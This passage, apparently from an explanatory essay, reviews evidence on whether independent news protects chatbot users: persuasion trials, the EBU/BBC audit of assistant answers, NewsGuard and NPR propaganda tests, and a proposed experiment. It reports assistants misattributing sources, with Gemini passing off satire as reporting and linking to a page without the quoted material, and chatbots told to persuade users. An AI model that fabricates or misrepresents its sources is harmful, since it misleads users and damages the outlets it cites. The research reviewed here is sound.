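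Researching the four subjects also made people agree more with progressive views and less with conservative ones, whether they used a chatbot or found pages themselves. The chatbots had no detectable extra leftward effect. The shift may reflect the subjects themselves, the evidence on them or a lean in both tools, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

In further trials with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to argue for one side or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction changed the result, but this doesn't show that the persuasive chatbot had no influence. In the large experiments, chatbots told to persuade moved opinions by several points, whereas this analysis measured whether people got better or worse at telling true statements from false ones. The persuasive chatbot argued for a side chosen at random, so shifts in opposite directions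 could cancel out in that average.

The trial also didn't compare chatbots with independent news specifically. People in the search group could open a newspaper, a campaign site or a blog, and search engines already showed some AI summaries. The chatbots were older than today's, and the researchers note that they didn't study the newest kind, which can search the web. When a chatbot can search the web, its answers depend more directly on what news organisations have published.

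### What happens to the news inside an answer

Good reporting protects chatbot users only if the chatbot's answers convey it accurately. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised one of the largest international audits of such answers with the BBC. For the resulting report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers.

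They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, and at least a minor one in 81 percent. Sourcing was the most common problem. In 31 percent of answers, the assistant gave no source, gave one that didn't support the claim, or made a claim about its sources that nobody could verify. Twenty percent had significant problems with accuracy, and 14 percent lacked context readers needed.

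Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, mostly with sourcing, which raised the average a great deal. The other three chatbots had significant problems in 30 to 37 percent of their answers, about 34 percent on average. A voter who knew this in 2025 would have had good reason to trust Gemini's citations less than ChatGPT's.

Leaving sourcing aside, the questions with the most problematic answers were often political. The journalists found significant problems in 48 percent of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war and 40 percent of answers about whether Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, was a dictator. The figure was 9 percent for answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Part of this gap may come from the grading, since journalists can disagree about what a fair answer on Orbán should include but not about the number of host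 countries.

People may believe an unreliable chatbot answer because it quotes a news outlet they trust. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a joke from one of the broadcaster's satirical programmes as if it were reporting. The link it gave led to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the quoted material.

The broadcasters had an interest in the result, because they want more control over how AI companies use their work and more prominence for it. Their method may also have produced some of the sourcing errors, because each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which most users would never write. The grades cover models from mid-2025, which companies have since replaced. In the BBC's part of the research, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51 percent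 in the first round, published in February 2025, to 37 percent in this one.

Faulty answers can harm news outlets as well as mislead users. In separate BBC research cited by the EBU, 42 percent of British adults said they would trust the original source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors. The EBU also reports that the Financial Times's visits from searches had fallen by 25 to 30 percent. If readers stop visiting, outlets that depend on advertising or subscriptions have less money for reporting, and chatbots have less reporting to draw on.

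### When reliable reporting is missing

Publishers can tell AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, not to visit their sites. The Reuters Institute found that by the end of 2023, 48 percent of the most widely used news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers. Publishers have good reason to do this, since they lose readers when a chatbot repeats their articles. But propagandists want their text repeated and have no reason to block crawlers, so each newspaper that blocks them makes the material they can still collect less reliable on average.

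It is unclear how much this harms answers, because a publisher may block crawlers that collect training text but allow those that fetch pages for live answers, or vice versa. In the audit for Innovating for the Public Good, local, regional and national news outlets together supplied more than a quarter of the citations in chatbots' answers about the 2026 midterms.

Web access can make chatbots more likely to repeat false claims. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests each month how often they do so. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the rate doubled in the year to August 2025, after AI companies had let their chatbots search the web and made them decline fewer questions. The broadcasters also found fewer refusals, down from 3 percent in the first BBC study to 0.5 percent. Answering more questions gives chatbots more chances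 to spread falsehoods, but also more chances to correct them.

NewsGuard argues in Lawfare that the risk is greatest for obscure stories with little mainstream coverage, where a handful of unreliable sites can shape the whole answer. NPR describes a working paper in which Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones sparse. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles in a model's training data can greatly improve its answers about the claims they cover. This is the most direct evidence that journalism protects chatbot users, including those who never read the articles.

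Waight and colleagues found similar evidence when they compared countries. Chatbots described China's government and leaders more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English, and the researchers found a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom. Such countries differ from freer ones in many other ways, but the team also found that training a model on Chinese state-scripted news made its answers more favourable, which supports the explanation that the media caused the pattern.

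In a study by the startup Forum AI, 35 percent of chatbot answers about foreign policy cited state-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT or China's Global Times, and for ChatGPT the share was 51 percent, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). A citation doesn't prove that the chatbot treated the outlet as reliable, since an answer about China's position can reasonably cite a Chinese newspaper. Another limitation is that Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model.

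In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard compared six chatbots with four search engines, using 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread. They asked two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the story in any way, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page of results repeated the falsehood.

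The chatbots failed less often than the search engines did, and cited state-aligned sites about as often as the search results linked to them. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled, all the chatbots rejected the premise. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links below them. For these stories, a voter would have done better to ask a chatbot than to rely on the summary, even though many people would think of search as the way to check a chatbot's answer.

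The test used only thirty questions, all about well-documented falsehoods that had already been fact-checked. The questions were all in English, the language with the most independent reporting. State-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones, which agrees with Wack's finding but rests on very few cases.

### Testing the whole claim

Pew recorded clicks, the broadcasters graded answers, and Luettgau and colleagues compared chatbots with search, but none of them tested whether chatbots influence people less where independent news is strong. The persuasion experiments by Fisher, Hackenburg, Velez and their colleagues didn't test this either, because they didn't vary whether participants received independent news.

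An experiment could do so before a vote on a little-known ballot measure. Researchers would randomly give half of the participants several weeks of free reporting on the measure from an independent newsroom. Separately, they would randomly assign everyone either a chatbot slanted towards one side or a balanced one. That makes four groups, and the protection from news is the amount by which it shrinks the effect of the slant:

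protection = (slanted − balanced, without news) − (slanted − balanced, with news)

Suppose that without the reporting, support for the measure averages 56 out of 100 with the slanted chatbot and 50 with the balanced one. With the reporting, the averages are 55 and 52. The slant raises support by 6 points without the reporting and by 3 with it, so the news halves the slant's effect. Both figures compare the slanted chatbot with the balanced one, so they exclude the reporting's own effect on opinion, which is 2 points with the balanced chatbot.

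Such an experiment would have to be large. In Velez and colleagues' study, a one-sided chatbot that discussed social media with participants moved their opinions by 0.17 SD. An experiment with about 1,100 people would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. Detecting that news had halved the effect would take about 17,000 people, because the difference would be half as large and would come from comparing two estimates, each with its own margin of error. Recording participants' opinions beforehand would reduce that number considerably.

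The researchers could also record who opened the articles and when. If the slant lost influence only among people who read the reporting after the conversation, the likely reason would be that they saw a rival account or checked the chatbot's claims. If the slant lost influence among people who had read the reporting earlier, they were probably protected by what they already knew.

To test the effect of the supply of articles, researchers would need a different experiment that varies the chatbot while keeping participants' news the same. One version of the chatbot could search the whole web, and another could search everything except independent news. Participants would ask both versions the same questions, and researchers would compare how accurate the answers were and what people believed afterwards.

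Neither experiment would show how a free press affects a country over decades, because researchers can't randomly assign countries a free press. They could compare districts before and after a local newspaper closes, but newspapers tend to close where readers have already stopped reading them, and those readers may have started asking chatbots before the closure.
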